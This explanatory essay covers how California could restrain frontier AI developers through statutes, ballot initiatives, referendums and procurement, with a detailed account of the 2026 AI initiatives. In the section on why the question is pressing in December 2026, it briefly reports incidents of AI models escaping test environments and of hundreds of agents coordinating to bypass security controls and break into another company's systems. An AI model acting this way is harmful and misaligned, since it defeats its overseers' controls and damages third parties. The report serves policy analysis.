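# State ballot measures, procurement bans and the legal limits of state power over frontier AI developers

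## What would it mean for a state to restrain a frontier AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, and Congress has passed no law on how they may build their models. Some Americans want the states, California above all, to slow or control this work. Besides ordinary legislation, they have proposed ballot measures, which put a law directly to voters, and procurement bans, under which a state refuses to buy from companies that fail to meet its conditions. Others want one national rule instead of fifty state ones, and some want neither.

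What a state could achieve with either tool depends on which companies it can reach and on how much it wants them to change.

### The companies and where they are

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of academics for advice on regulating advanced AI. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), describes foundation models as general-purpose systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can support many applications. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. The report's examples from March 2025 came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent.

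A statute needs a more precise definition than "most capable". California's main law on the subject is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

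Both numbers stand in for a model's danger, which nobody can measure directly before the model exists. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but necessary and advise lawmakers to plan for changing them. SB 53 accordingly requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year.

Location matters because a state's authority over a company depends largely on the company's ties to that state. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a San Francisco head office, though the company is incorporated in Delaware. OpenAI is also based in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI confidentially files for IPO* (2026). Google and Meta are nearby, in Mountain View and Menlo Park. Microsoft, which also trains its own models, is in Redmond, Washington. The clearest outlier is Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which SpaceX acquired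 in February 2026. SpaceX is a Texas corporation with its head office in Starbase, Texas, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

It is harder to tell where staff work, and office leases are the best clue. *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026) reports that Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to roughly 5,300 by late September 2026. The company has taken nearly a million square feet in San Francisco's Financial District, though that doesn't show how many of the 5,300 work there. The wider office market also suggests that AI staff are concentrated in the city. *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026), citing a property-market study, reports that AI firms make up 46% of demand for tech offices in the United States, with a quarter of it in one San Francisco district. The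 office of the Governor of California (2026) counts 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as Californian.

The computers are mostly outside California. The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers around the world, and the American ones cluster in Texas (15 sites), Ohio and Virginia (7 each), and Nebraska and Iowa (4 each). None of the five largest is in California. The five with the most planned capacity in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee.

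| Developer | Head office | A large data center it uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | San Francisco, California | New Carlisle, Indiana (owner: Amazon) |
| OpenAI | San Francisco, California | Stargate Abilene, Texas (owner: Oracle) |
| Google | Mountain View, California | Papillion, Nebraska |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Prometheus, Ohio |
| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia |
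| SpaceX (xAI) | Starbase, Texas | Colossus 2, Tennessee |

Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's November ranking puts Colossus 2 second at 946 megawatts, while its general data page puts it first at 1,246. New construction might explain the gap, but so might ordinary error, since Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4.

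The owner and the user of a site can also be different companies. Colossus 1, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceX's AI business, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. So a San Francisco company can run its models in Tennessee on machines owned by a Texas company. California can give orders to the San Francisco company, but its inspectors have no right to enter the Memphis building. Tennessee has authority over the building, but the San Francisco company could move its work to another site.

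### Four steps of restraint

Restraint can mean anything from extra paperwork to a halted training run. In order of increasing force, it can be sorted into disclosure, testing, delay and stopping.

Under a disclosure rule, a developer must tell the state or the public what it is doing, and may then go ahead. SB 53 is mostly a disclosure rule. A large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The developer writes the plan itself, and no official has to approve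 the model, but the developer must follow its plan and faces civil penalties for violations. Brookings, the Washington think tank, describes SB 53 as the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI.

Testing brings in outside evaluators, which SB 53 does not quite require. A large developer must explain its approach to third-party assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part, but a company that used none could apparently comply by saying so. A testing mandate has to settle who picks the testers, how much access they get and, most importantly, what happens after a bad result. If nothing happens, the test is only a more trustworthy form of disclosure, but it works as a delay if the model has to pass before the company can use or sell it.

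A state could delay new models by imposing a waiting period, holding a model back until a review ends, or capping the computing power a company uses for research. A cap should make each new model arrive later without forbidding any particular one. Competition starts to matter once a state imposes delay, because a company that waits may lose ground to rivals outside the state's reach.

Stopping a developer means ordering it not to train a model, not to release it, or to withdraw it from use. The order might cover one model in an emergency, or a whole class of models for years. Stopping training would have a much wider effect than stopping a release. A ban on offering a model in California would leave it on sale in Nevada, but an order to end the training run would keep it from everyone.

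What a rule covers at each step also depends on which activity triggers it. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a duty that begins at deployment does not cover a model that the company uses only in-house. This gap matters because recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human work, happens inside the company, possibly long before any release. SB 53 covers internal use mainly through disclosure, with large developers sending the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks, normally every three months.

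### State power and federal power

The US Constitution gives the federal government a list of powers, including the power to regulate trade between the states, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. States therefore hold a general power to protect health, safety and welfare, known as the "police power". The Supreme Court relied on it in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) to uphold compulsory smallpox vaccination. A state doesn't need specific permission in the Constitution to regulate a risky technology, so legal disputes are usually over whether the Constitution or federal law forbids the rule.

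Valid federal law can forbid a state from restraining a frontier AI developer. Article VI makes the Constitution and federal statutes supreme over state law, including state constitutions. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), New York had granted a monopoly over steamboats in its waters, and the Supreme Court held that the monopoly had to give way to a federal statute that licensed coastal vessels. This is now called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can find that state and federal law conflict or that federal law occupies the whole field. Without a federal law, there is usually no preemption, though courts enforce some constitutional limits on states even when Congress has not legislated.

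A state can bind private companies by statute, which is a law that the legislature passes and the governor normally signs. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, so it never became law. He signed SB 53, a weaker bill, a year later.

An executive order is an instruction from a governor or president to the government's own agencies. It can use existing legal powers but can't create new ones over private companies. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety plans, which revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order led to recommendations in November. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) lists independent testing, a state power to shut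 down dangerous models in an emergency, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. These cover testing, delay and stopping, but developers don't have to follow them unless lawmakers or voters turn them into law.

Presidents face the same limit. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order directing federal lawyers to challenge states in court over AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome, but the order doesn't repeal those laws.

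Courts decide whether a statute or order is valid and how it applies, and a judge can block a law while the case is pending. Courts act only when someone sues, so a state rule of doubtful legality can stay in force for some time if nobody challenges it.

### Voters as lawmakers, and the state as a customer

California voters can also make statutes themselves, a power that *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) traces to constitutional amendments of 1911. An initiative begins with a petition proposing a law or constitutional amendment, which takes effect if a majority votes for it. A referendum, in California law, is a petition against a statute that the legislature has already passed. If it gathers enough signatures, the statute is suspended until voters accept or reject it. People who want to restrain AI developers would use an initiative, while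 a company that disliked a new AI statute could try a referendum.

An initiative can get past a reluctant legislature or a governor's veto. But the US Constitution limits it in the same way as a law passed by legislators, and federal law can override either one.

Ballot measures and ordinary bills normally use the state's power to regulate. A regulation applies to every company that does the regulated thing, whether or not it deals with the government, and the state can punish violations. As a buyer, the state acts more like any other customer, choosing its suppliers and setting terms in its contracts. It might refuse to deal with certain companies, or require a vendor certification, which is a statement a company must make about its policies or products before it can get a contract. In a March 2026 order on AI contracting, the Governor of California (2026) asked for proposals to keep state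 bodies from contracting with companies that courts have found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties.

In principle, a buyer could ask for any of the four steps, even a promise to stop training. But a company that rejects the terms loses only the sale and can keep building its models. The two roles can also overlap, since voters could pass an initiative that sets rules for what the state buys.

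### Why the question is pressing in December 2026

A state that restrained a frontier AI developer would partly be responding to a series of accidents. Newsroom America refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. In one, as the lawyer Goli Mahdavi describes it in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, hundreds of AI agents worked together to get around security controls and break into another company's systems. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that experts disagree on how likely severe harm is.

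People in the industry have also begun to ask for limits. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that urged the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote in December that governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, according to Newsweek.

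These calls don't mean that the companies will slow down on their own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock-market filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators voluntarily but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. On his reading, Anthropic also treats recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and warns that it would lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, a voluntary pause by one company is unlikely, and a binding rule would have to cover its competitors too.

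Congress hasn't enacted a federal framework. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft would create one and displace state laws on AI model development for three years, but no member has formally introduced it. California lawmakers introduced several bills on 7 December that together cover all four steps, up to an outright moratorium in one bill, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that the legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI legislation after taking office that month.

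## How does a California ballot measure become law, and who can undo it?

An initiative filed in December 2026 would normally go before California's voters in November 2028. Most of that wait comes from the election calendar. A well-funded campaign could finish the paperwork and the signature drive in about six months.

### From draft to petition

The sponsors, whom California law calls proponents, first write the full text of the law. They can hire their own lawyers or, with the signatures of 25 voters, ask the legislature's drafting office for help. They then send the text to the state Attorney General with a $2,000 fee, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Initiative Guide* (2017). The state refunds the fee if the measure qualifies for the ballot within two years.

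The Attorney General posts the text for 30 days of public comment. The proponents can amend it during that time and for five days afterwards, as long as they keep to the original subject. Two state finance offices have 50 days from the filing to estimate what the measure would cost or save state and local governments. The Attorney General then has 15 days to write an official title and summary, which the proponents must print at the top of every signature page. Many signers probably read nothing else, so the Attorney General, an elected politician, has some influence over a measure's chances.

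These deadlines add up to about 65 days. An initiative to create a state AI safety commission took 66 days, from its filing on 1 December 2025 to its clearance for signature gathering on 5 February 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*.

Proponents then have 180 days to collect signatures. The California Constitution's *Article II Voting, Initiative and Referendum, and Recall* requires a proposed statute to have signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a constitutional amendment 8%. For the 2026 ballot, this meant 546,651 signatures for a statute and 874,641 for an amendment, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide*.

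Those signature requirements were unusually low because they were based on the 2022 election, when a fall in turnout cut them by 12.5%, according to Ballotpedia's *How many signatures are needed for initiatives in California?*. Turnout was much higher in November 2026, when Xavier Becerra and his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, together received about 13.32 million votes. That raises the requirements by 22%, to roughly 666,000 signatures for a statute and 1,066,000 for an amendment. The exact numbers depend on the certified results, which are due by 11 December, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

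County officials check a random sample of the signatures to estimate how many are valid. If the estimate is more than 110% of the required number, the petition passes, and if it is below 95%, the petition fails. For results in between, officials must check every signature, which takes up to 60 more business days. Campaigns therefore aim well above the minimum. The California Secretary of State (2026) announced in April that a voter-identification amendment had passed the sample test, which required an estimate of at least 962,106 valid signatures because the minimum was 874,641. A new AI statute would need an estimate of about 733,000 to pass on the sample alone.

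The legislature has a small role in the process. Once a campaign has collected a quarter of the signatures it needs, committees of both houses must hold joint public hearings on the measure, but lawmakers can't amend it or keep it off the ballot.

### Why the vote would be in 2028

California used to put initiatives on primary ballots. Since 2011, they have gone only to special statewide elections or, under section 9016 of the California Elections Code, to the general election in November of even-numbered years. The California Attorney General's *Initiative 25-0019A1* (2025) summarizes a petition to repeal that restriction, but the proposal didn't reach the November 2026 ballot.

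A measure must qualify at least 131 days before the vote. For the election of 7 November 2028, the deadline is 29 June 2028. A campaign that filed on 15 December 2026 and used all the time allowed would still have months to spare:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public comment | 30 days | 14 January 2027 |
| Fiscal estimate | 50 days from filing | 3 February 2027 |
| Title and summary | 15 more days | 18 February 2027 |
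| Signature gathering | 180 days | 17 August 2027 |
| Raw count and random sample | 38 business days | Mid-October 2027 |
| Full check, if necessary | 60 business days | January 2028 |
| Qualification | 131 days before the vote | 29 June 2028 |
| Vote | | 7 November 2028 |

By the same arithmetic, a slow campaign could file as late as June 2027, or early September if it was confident of passing the random sample. Anyone who wants an AI measure on that ballot would be starting almost from nothing. None of the 14 propositions in the California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2026) concerned AI. In late October, the Secretary of State listed only one proposal awaiting a title and summary, which was about how to count votes in primaries.

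A special election could bring the vote forward by about a year. The governor may call one for a particular initiative, and a qualified initiative can also go on the ballot at a statewide special election held for another reason. The vote must come at least 131 days after officials certify the measure. If a campaign filed in mid-December 2026, gathered its signatures in two months and passed the random sample, it could be ready by June 2027, so the earliest vote would be around the end of October 2027. But a governor who strongly wanted AI legislation would probably try the legislature first. Special elections are also risky for the people who ask for them. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger called one in 2005 for a package of his own reforms, and voters rejected every measure on the ballot.

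An initiative that wins a majority takes effect on the fifth day after the Secretary of State files the official result, unless the text sets a later date. An initiative passed in November 2028 would therefore take effect around 20 December. If voters approve two conflicting measures, the one with more "yes" votes prevails, but only on the provisions that conflict. A company that feared a strict AI initiative could sponsor a milder rival on the same ballot and try to win more votes for it.

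### How often initiatives succeed

From 1911 to December 2025, Californians submitted 2,152 initiatives for a title and summary, according to Klaus and colleagues. Of these, 401 reached the ballot, and voters passed about 140, which is 35% of those on the ballot and 6.5% of all filings.

The 6.5% figure understates the chances of a well-funded campaign. Filing is cheap (the fee was $200 until 2016), so the total includes many proposals from people who had no money to gather signatures. It also counts some measures more than once, since proponents often file several versions and circulate the one that polls best. Most failures come at the signature stage, where success depends largely on money. For a campaign that can pay professional signature gatherers, a better starting estimate is closer to the 35%.

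Whether an AI measure would do better or worse than that depends mainly on who opposes it. Klaus and colleagues, one of whom has polled Californians on ballot measures for many years, write that voters in doubt tend to vote "no". Opponents therefore only have to persuade voters that a measure is confusing or risky, and frontier developers could easily pay for the advertisements. But voters also look at who is backing each side, so a measure that the companies visibly opposed might benefit from public distrust of them.

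### Trading a petition for a statute

Since 2014, proponents have been able to withdraw an initiative even after gathering enough signatures. A measure becomes "eligible" once officials verify its signatures, but it doesn't become "qualified" until the 131st day before the election. Until then, its proponents can offer to drop it in exchange for a bill they like. The California Secretary of State already lists one eligible measure for November 2028, on home loans for University of California staff. Officials verified its signatures in October 2026.

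The best-known trade of this kind involved technology companies. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real-estate developer, spent more than $3 million on a 2018 initiative to give Californians new rights over their personal data, and gathered over 600,000 signatures. Google, Facebook and several telecommunications companies each gave $200,000 to a committee opposing it. Amending the initiative would have required a 70% vote of each house, while a law passed by the legislature itself would be easier to change later. Lawmakers wrote a privacy bill in about a week, and both houses passed it unanimously. Governor Jerry Brown signed it on 28 June 2018, the last day Mactaggart could withdraw his initiative.

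The companies then lobbied to narrow the new statute before it took effect. They got less than they wanted, but Mactaggart decided the law needed protection and took Proposition 24 to voters in 2020. He faced little organized opposition this time, and his side spent roughly $7 million, most of it his own money, while opponents spent a small fraction of that. The measure passed with 56% of the vote, although some civil-liberties groups, including the ACLU's California affiliates, opposed it as too weak. Proposition 24 created a privacy agency and lets the legislature amend the law by a simple majority, but only in ways that further its purposes.

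An AI campaign with a credible petition could use this route to get a statute in the summer of 2027 or 2028, without waiting for a vote. But this would be an ordinary statute, which the next legislature could weaken.

### Who can change an initiative afterwards

The legislature can amend or repeal an initiative statute only with the voters' approval, unless the initiative itself permits changes without it. *How California lives with two legislatures*, an article on SCOCAblog, a legal blog about the state's supreme court, describes this as a trump card that gives the electorate the final say. The restriction isn't limited to changes in the initiative's text. SCOCAblog's *The Blattner doctrine* treats any later statute that operates within an initiative's scope as an amendment. The California Supreme Court took a somewhat narrower view in *People v. Superior Court (Pearson)* (2010), holding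 that lawmakers may still address related matters that the initiative neither authorizes nor prohibits.

A measure's proponents decide how easily the legislature can amend it, and their choices have varied widely. Section 1431.4 of the California Civil Code, from a 1986 initiative on liability for damages, allows amendments that further the measure's purposes if two-thirds of each house agree. Proposition 24 requires only a majority. Proposition 22, the 2020 measure on app-based drivers, requires seven-eighths, which in practice nearly rules out amendments.

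Making a measure hard to amend protects it from lobbyists, but it's a problem for a law about AI. SB 53's computing threshold is reviewed every year. If an initiative fixed such a number and didn't permit amendments, voters normally couldn't correct an error discovered in early 2029 until the November 2030 election. A better design would let an agency adjust the threshold within stated limits, or let a majority of lawmakers tighten the rules but require a larger majority to loosen them.

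Proponents can also write their measure as a constitutional amendment. This takes about 400,000 more signatures, but the legislature then can't change the amendment without another popular vote. It also overrides most conflicting parts of the state constitution, though not federal law.

### How courts can undo an initiative

A California initiative may cover only one subject, and one that covers more has no effect. Courts accept provisions that are "reasonably germane" to a common theme, and they have rarely struck down measures on this ground. In *Senate v. Jones* (1999), however, the state supreme court removed a measure from the ballot because it combined legislators' pay with the redrawing of electoral districts. An initiative about testing and pausing frontier models should satisfy the rule, but one that also covered compensation for displaced workers and electricity prices near data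 centers would risk a lawsuit.

Section 12 of article II forbids a ballot measure that "names or identifies any private corporation to perform any function". The ban also covers powers and duties, so an initiative can't order OpenAI or Anthropic by name to do something. It can impose duties on every company above a given level of computing power or revenue, although a definition that fitted only one company might be vulnerable. If an initiative appointed a particular nonprofit to test frontier models, a court would probably strike out the appointment, so it would be safer to have a state agency choose the testers.

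If a provision with this kind of defect is severable, a court can remove it and keep the rest of the measure. In *Calfarm Insurance Co. v. Deukmejian* (1989), the California Supreme Court found that an insurance initiative had violated section 12 by setting up a consumer-advocacy corporation, but it removed that part and kept most of the rest. Courts ask whether the remaining text still makes grammatical sense, whether it can work on its own, and whether voters would have wanted it without the missing part. Proponents usually add a clause asking for severance, though it doesn't bind the court. They can improve their chances by putting legally risky provisions in separate sections, so that a court could, for example, strike down a cap on training and keep the disclosure rules.

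Some initiatives survive a challenge under the US Constitution. The US Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to Proposition 12, a 2018 initiative on the housing of farm animals. But the officials who must defend an initiative may never have wanted it, which is usually not a problem for an ordinary statute.

*Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013) arose from Proposition 8, a 2008 initiative that banned same-sex marriage in California. A federal trial judge ruled the ban unconstitutional, and when the governor and the Attorney General declined to appeal, the measure's official proponents did. California's supreme court advised in 2011 that proponents may speak for the state when its officials refuse. The US Supreme Court nevertheless held, by five votes to four, that the proponents had no standing to appeal. Anyone who appeals in federal court needs a personal stake in the outcome, and after the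 election the proponents had no greater stake than any other supporter of the measure. The trial judge's ruling therefore stood.

Proponents can still defend their measure in California's courts. In a federal case, they may help defend it at trial, but if they lose and the state doesn't appeal, they can't appeal on their own. A developer challenging an AI initiative would therefore have good reason to sue in federal court, particularly if the governor had opposed the measure. Proponents could try to write the measure to avoid this problem, for instance by giving an independent state agency the duty and the money to defend it. A 2016 initiative on condoms in pornographic films would have gone further by making its proponent a state employee for this purpose. Voters rejected it, so no court had to decide whether that arrangement would work.

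### The referendum as the industry's tool

To force a referendum on a new AI statute, a company must file its petition within 90 days of the law's enactment, with as many signatures as an initiative statute needs, currently about 666,000. According to the California Secretary of State, the statute ceases to have effect as soon as the raw count of signatures reaches 100% of the requirement, before officials have checked whether the signatures are valid. The suspension ends before the vote only if the petition is found to have too few valid signatures or its proponents withdraw it.

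How long a referendum delays a law depends on the year the law is signed. Most California statutes take effect on 1 January after they pass. A referendum against an AI law signed in September 2027 would go to voters in November 2028 and delay the law by about eleven months. If the governor signed the same law in September 2028, the petition would almost certainly miss that year's ballot, and the law would remain suspended until November 2030. A referendum similarly delayed California's ban on single-use plastic bags. Bag manufacturers began the referendum in October 2014, and voters did not uphold the ban until November 2016, by 53% to 47%. The delay gave the manufacturers more than a year of additional sales. Frontier AI developers release new models every few months, so a delay of this length might be worth more to a company than winning the vote.

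Companies also have a fair chance of winning a referendum. Voters rejected 29 of the 50 statutes put to a referendum from 1912 to 2016, according to the Secretary of State's list. Unsure voters tend to vote "no", which used to hurt the law because a "no" vote was a vote to repeal it. Ballots now offer a choice between "Keep the law" and "Overturn the law", which may help the law's defenders a little.

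Referendums also lead to bargains. Proponents can file a withdrawal that takes effect only if the legislature enacts a particular bill. In 2023, restaurant chains dropped a referendum against a law on fast-food workers after the legislature agreed to replace the law with a compromise that raised wages but gave a new industry council less power.

Lawmakers can prevent a referendum on a bill by passing it as an "urgency statute", which takes effect immediately. Article II exempts urgency statutes from referendums, along with statutes that call elections or provide for taxes and current state expenses. Under article IV, an urgency statute needs two-thirds of each house and a statement of why public peace, health or safety requires immediate action. Democrats have held more than two-thirds of both houses in recent years, but an AI bill that divided the party could easily fall short. An urgency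 statute also may not create a public office or change an office's duties, so a bill that set up a new AI regulator might have to remain open to a referendum. By contrast, companies can't suspend an initiative by petition once voters have passed it, and they would have to win a new initiative of their own to repeal it.

An industry can use an initiative to exempt itself from a statute, as Uber, Lyft and other app companies did in 2020. The year before, California had passed a law that made it much harder to treat drivers as independent contractors. The companies responded with Proposition 22, which exempted their drivers from the law's main test and gave them a narrower set of benefits. They spent about $200 million, then a record for a California ballot measure. Opponents spent about $20 million, most of it from labor unions. The measure passed that November with 59% of the vote.

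Opponents then sued, and a trial judge declared all of Proposition 22 invalid in 2021. An appeals court restored most of it in 2023 but struck out a part that limited what lawmakers could do about collective bargaining. In 2024, the California Supreme Court upheld what remained, rejecting the argument that only the legislature could decide which workers get workers' compensation. The drivers are still contractors, and changing that through the legislature would take a seven-eighths vote in each house.

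## What have AI ballot measures proposed so far, and what became of them?

Sponsors filed five AI initiatives for California's November 2026 ballot, but none reached it. Californians could have been the first voters in the country to decide on such a measure, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*.

| Initiative | Sponsor | Main proposal | Outcome |
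| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Commission (25-0034) | Alexander Oldham | Let a state commission delay developers with weak safety practices | Withdrawn, February 2026 |
| Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission (25-0033) | Alexander Oldham | Make AI companies with a public mission prove that they serve it | Withdrawn, February 2026 |
| Charitable Research Oversight Board | Poornima Ramarao and a nonprofit coalition | Let the state reverse a nonprofit's conversion into a business | Did not reach the ballot |
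| Kids AI Safety Act (25-0025) | Common Sense Media | Ban some chatbots for minors | Replaced by a joint measure with OpenAI |
| Chatbot safety (25-0036) | OpenAI, later with Common Sense Media | Set child-safety rules for chatbots | Abandoned in favor of a bill |

### A commission that could delay new models

Oldham's AI Safety Commission initiative came closest to restraining frontier developers. According to Ballotpedia, the version he filed on 1 December 2025 would have required the state to license AI companies. The amended text of January 2026, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, replaced the licenses with a yearly certificate.

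A company had to meet three conditions to fall under the measure. It needed either its main frontier research site or at least 100 frontier AI staff in California. It had to meet at least two of six size criteria, such as a valuation above $10 billion or more than $500 million a year in AI research spending. It also had to control a model above a capability threshold, which the commission would set and revise at least once a year. Until the commission set a threshold, a model would qualify if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, if it passed licensing exams in three of five professions, or if it could work on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help.

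Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would almost certainly have qualified. Whether SpaceX did would have depended on how many AI staff it kept in California. The measure exempted models that anyone may download and modify, but required companies to assess the risks before releasing such models.

Most of the duties applied when a company planned a "capability expansion". Under the interim rules, this included training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, letting a system run for more than 24 hours without a human check, and enabling any recursive self-improvement. Unlike SB 53, the measure could therefore have delayed work on models that a company used only in-house. Another interim trigger was a 20% gain on one of four named benchmarks, which was impossible for the leading models because they already scored around 90% or more on them.

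Each company would publish a plan for preventing, reducing or paying for five kinds of harm: job losses, safety failures, loss of human control, damage to democracy and concentration of power. The commission would compare the plan with industry best practices, meaning measures that at least one frontier developer had already successfully adopted. A company that matched them would receive a certificate and could expand after 14 days' notice. Any other company would have to give 45 days' notice, and the commission could then delay the expansion for up to 180 days.

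The commission could delay a company only if it found that a certified company was already doing better and that, without a delay, the less careful company would get ahead of it. It therefore could not delay all frontier developers at once, or delay anyone for lacking good practices that no company had. The measure could have kept a careless company behind a careful one, but it could not have limited how fast the careful one moved. An industry-wide cap on recursive self-improvement, like the one in Newsom's November 2026 recommendations, would have required some other power.

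The text may have contained such a power. Another clause let the commission require its own approval before any "high-risk" expansion, and the ban on industry-wide delays mentioned only formal delay orders. If the commission had refused every approval, a court would have had to decide whether the refusals amounted to an illegal delay.

The commission could issue an emergency order stopping a company immediately if it had substantial evidence of a clear danger of catastrophic harm, an imminent loss of human control, or an attempt to get around required safety controls. The order would lapse after 14 days unless the commission held a hearing, after which it could extend the order for up to 60 days. That might be long enough to fix a dangerous model before its release, but it is far short of a moratorium.

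The measure was weaker on testing. The commission could audit companies and certify independent evaluators to help, but no model had to pass an outside test. The commission could demand changes to a model's training as a condition of approval only if the training took place in California on Californian infrastructure, or if it used data that the company had obtained unlawfully from Californians. Since the largest data centers are in other states, most big training runs would have been exempt from such conditions. A delay order could still have covered a run in Texas if staff in San Francisco were directing it.

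A company that defied a delay or emergency order faced a fine of up to 20% of its revenue from California users during the violation. Executives who knowingly allowed violations were personally liable for up to $1 million each time. Some deliberate acts, such as lying to the commission about a model's capabilities, were felonies punishable by two to six years in prison.

The companies would also have paid for the commission, through registration fees and a yearly assessment of up to 0.5% of their California revenue, capped at $20 million. A company charged the full rate would reach the cap at $4 billion in California revenue. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), in *A.G. File No. 2025-034*, estimated that the commission would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year and that the companies' payments would generally cover this. The office, which gives the legislature nonpartisan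 fiscal advice, added that companies might change their research or investment in California, with uncertain effects on tax revenue.

### OpenAI's complaint and Oldham's withdrawal

Oldham had no experience of political campaigns and had worked for years in his family's small boat-charter business. SFist reported that he told Politico he wrote both of his initiatives without lawyers, using chatbots for help with the law. The AI Safety Commission measure contained at least one mistake, since it was to take effect the day after the vote, earlier than the state constitution allows.

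OpenAI looked into Oldham's background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic. His mother was friends with, and had previously invested with, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. The company asked California's campaign watchdog, the Fair Political Practices Commission, to investigate Oldham's connections to the technology industry. OpenAI also questioned whether he had ties to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), the group behind Ramarao's initiative.

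Oldham replied that he and his stepsister hadn't been close since his stepfather's death 20 years earlier, that her job was "a pure coincidence", and that he had never heard of CANI. Anthropic denied any association with the measures and opposed them.

A family connection is weak evidence that Anthropic was involved in the proposal, which would have exposed the company to the commission's fines and emergency orders. The suspicion wasn't absurd, though, since a developer that trusted its own safety practices could have gained from a rule that held back only rivals with weaker ones.

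Oldham withdrew both measures about three weeks after the state cleared them for signature gathering, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046* (Hackeling, 2026) notified county officials on 26 February that the AI Safety Commission measure was out of circulation.

The measure would probably have failed anyway. Oldham told Politico that he had never intended a serious campaign and only wanted to draw attention to the issue. Ballotpedia puts the average cost of a California initiative campaign in 2024 at $15.08 per required signature. At that rate, a campaign for a statute would cost about $8.2 million in 2026 and $10 million in 2028, when more signatures are required. The measure's withdrawal is therefore poor evidence of how voters would treat a similar but well-funded proposal. It does show that individual sponsors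 should expect a frontier developer to investigate them.

### Holding AI companies to a public purpose

Oldham's companion initiative, 25-0033, would have created a second commission in the state's Department of Justice. It would have applied to AI companies organized as nonprofits or public benefit corporations (businesses with a stated social purpose). According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*, these companies would have had to show how they benefited the public, help workers displaced by AI, and get the commission's approval before substantially expanding a model's capabilities.

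On paper, that approval requirement was stricter than anything certified companies faced under the AI Safety Commission measure. But the official summary describes the companies subject to the requirement as incorporated "under California law". If that phrase applied to public benefit corporations as well as nonprofits, the measure would not have covered Anthropic, which is incorporated in Delaware.

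Ramarao, the mother of former OpenAI employee Suchir Balaji, who died in November 2024, proposed a narrower initiative. It would have created a board with the power to reverse a research charity's conversion into a for-profit company, including any conversion since the start of 2024. It would also have required the organization to keep using its assets for their original charitable purpose. The measure would have reopened OpenAI's restructuring, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware had agreed to allow after the company promised to place roughly 25% of its assets in a nonprofit, according to CalMatters.

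A state that can undo a company's corporate structure has considerable power over it, but this is an indirect way to make AI development safer. The board could have returned OpenAI to nonprofit control without changing what its researchers were building. CalMatters reported that both this measure and Oldham's companion initiative included a power to shut down AI models, though Ballotpedia does not mention that power in its descriptions of them.

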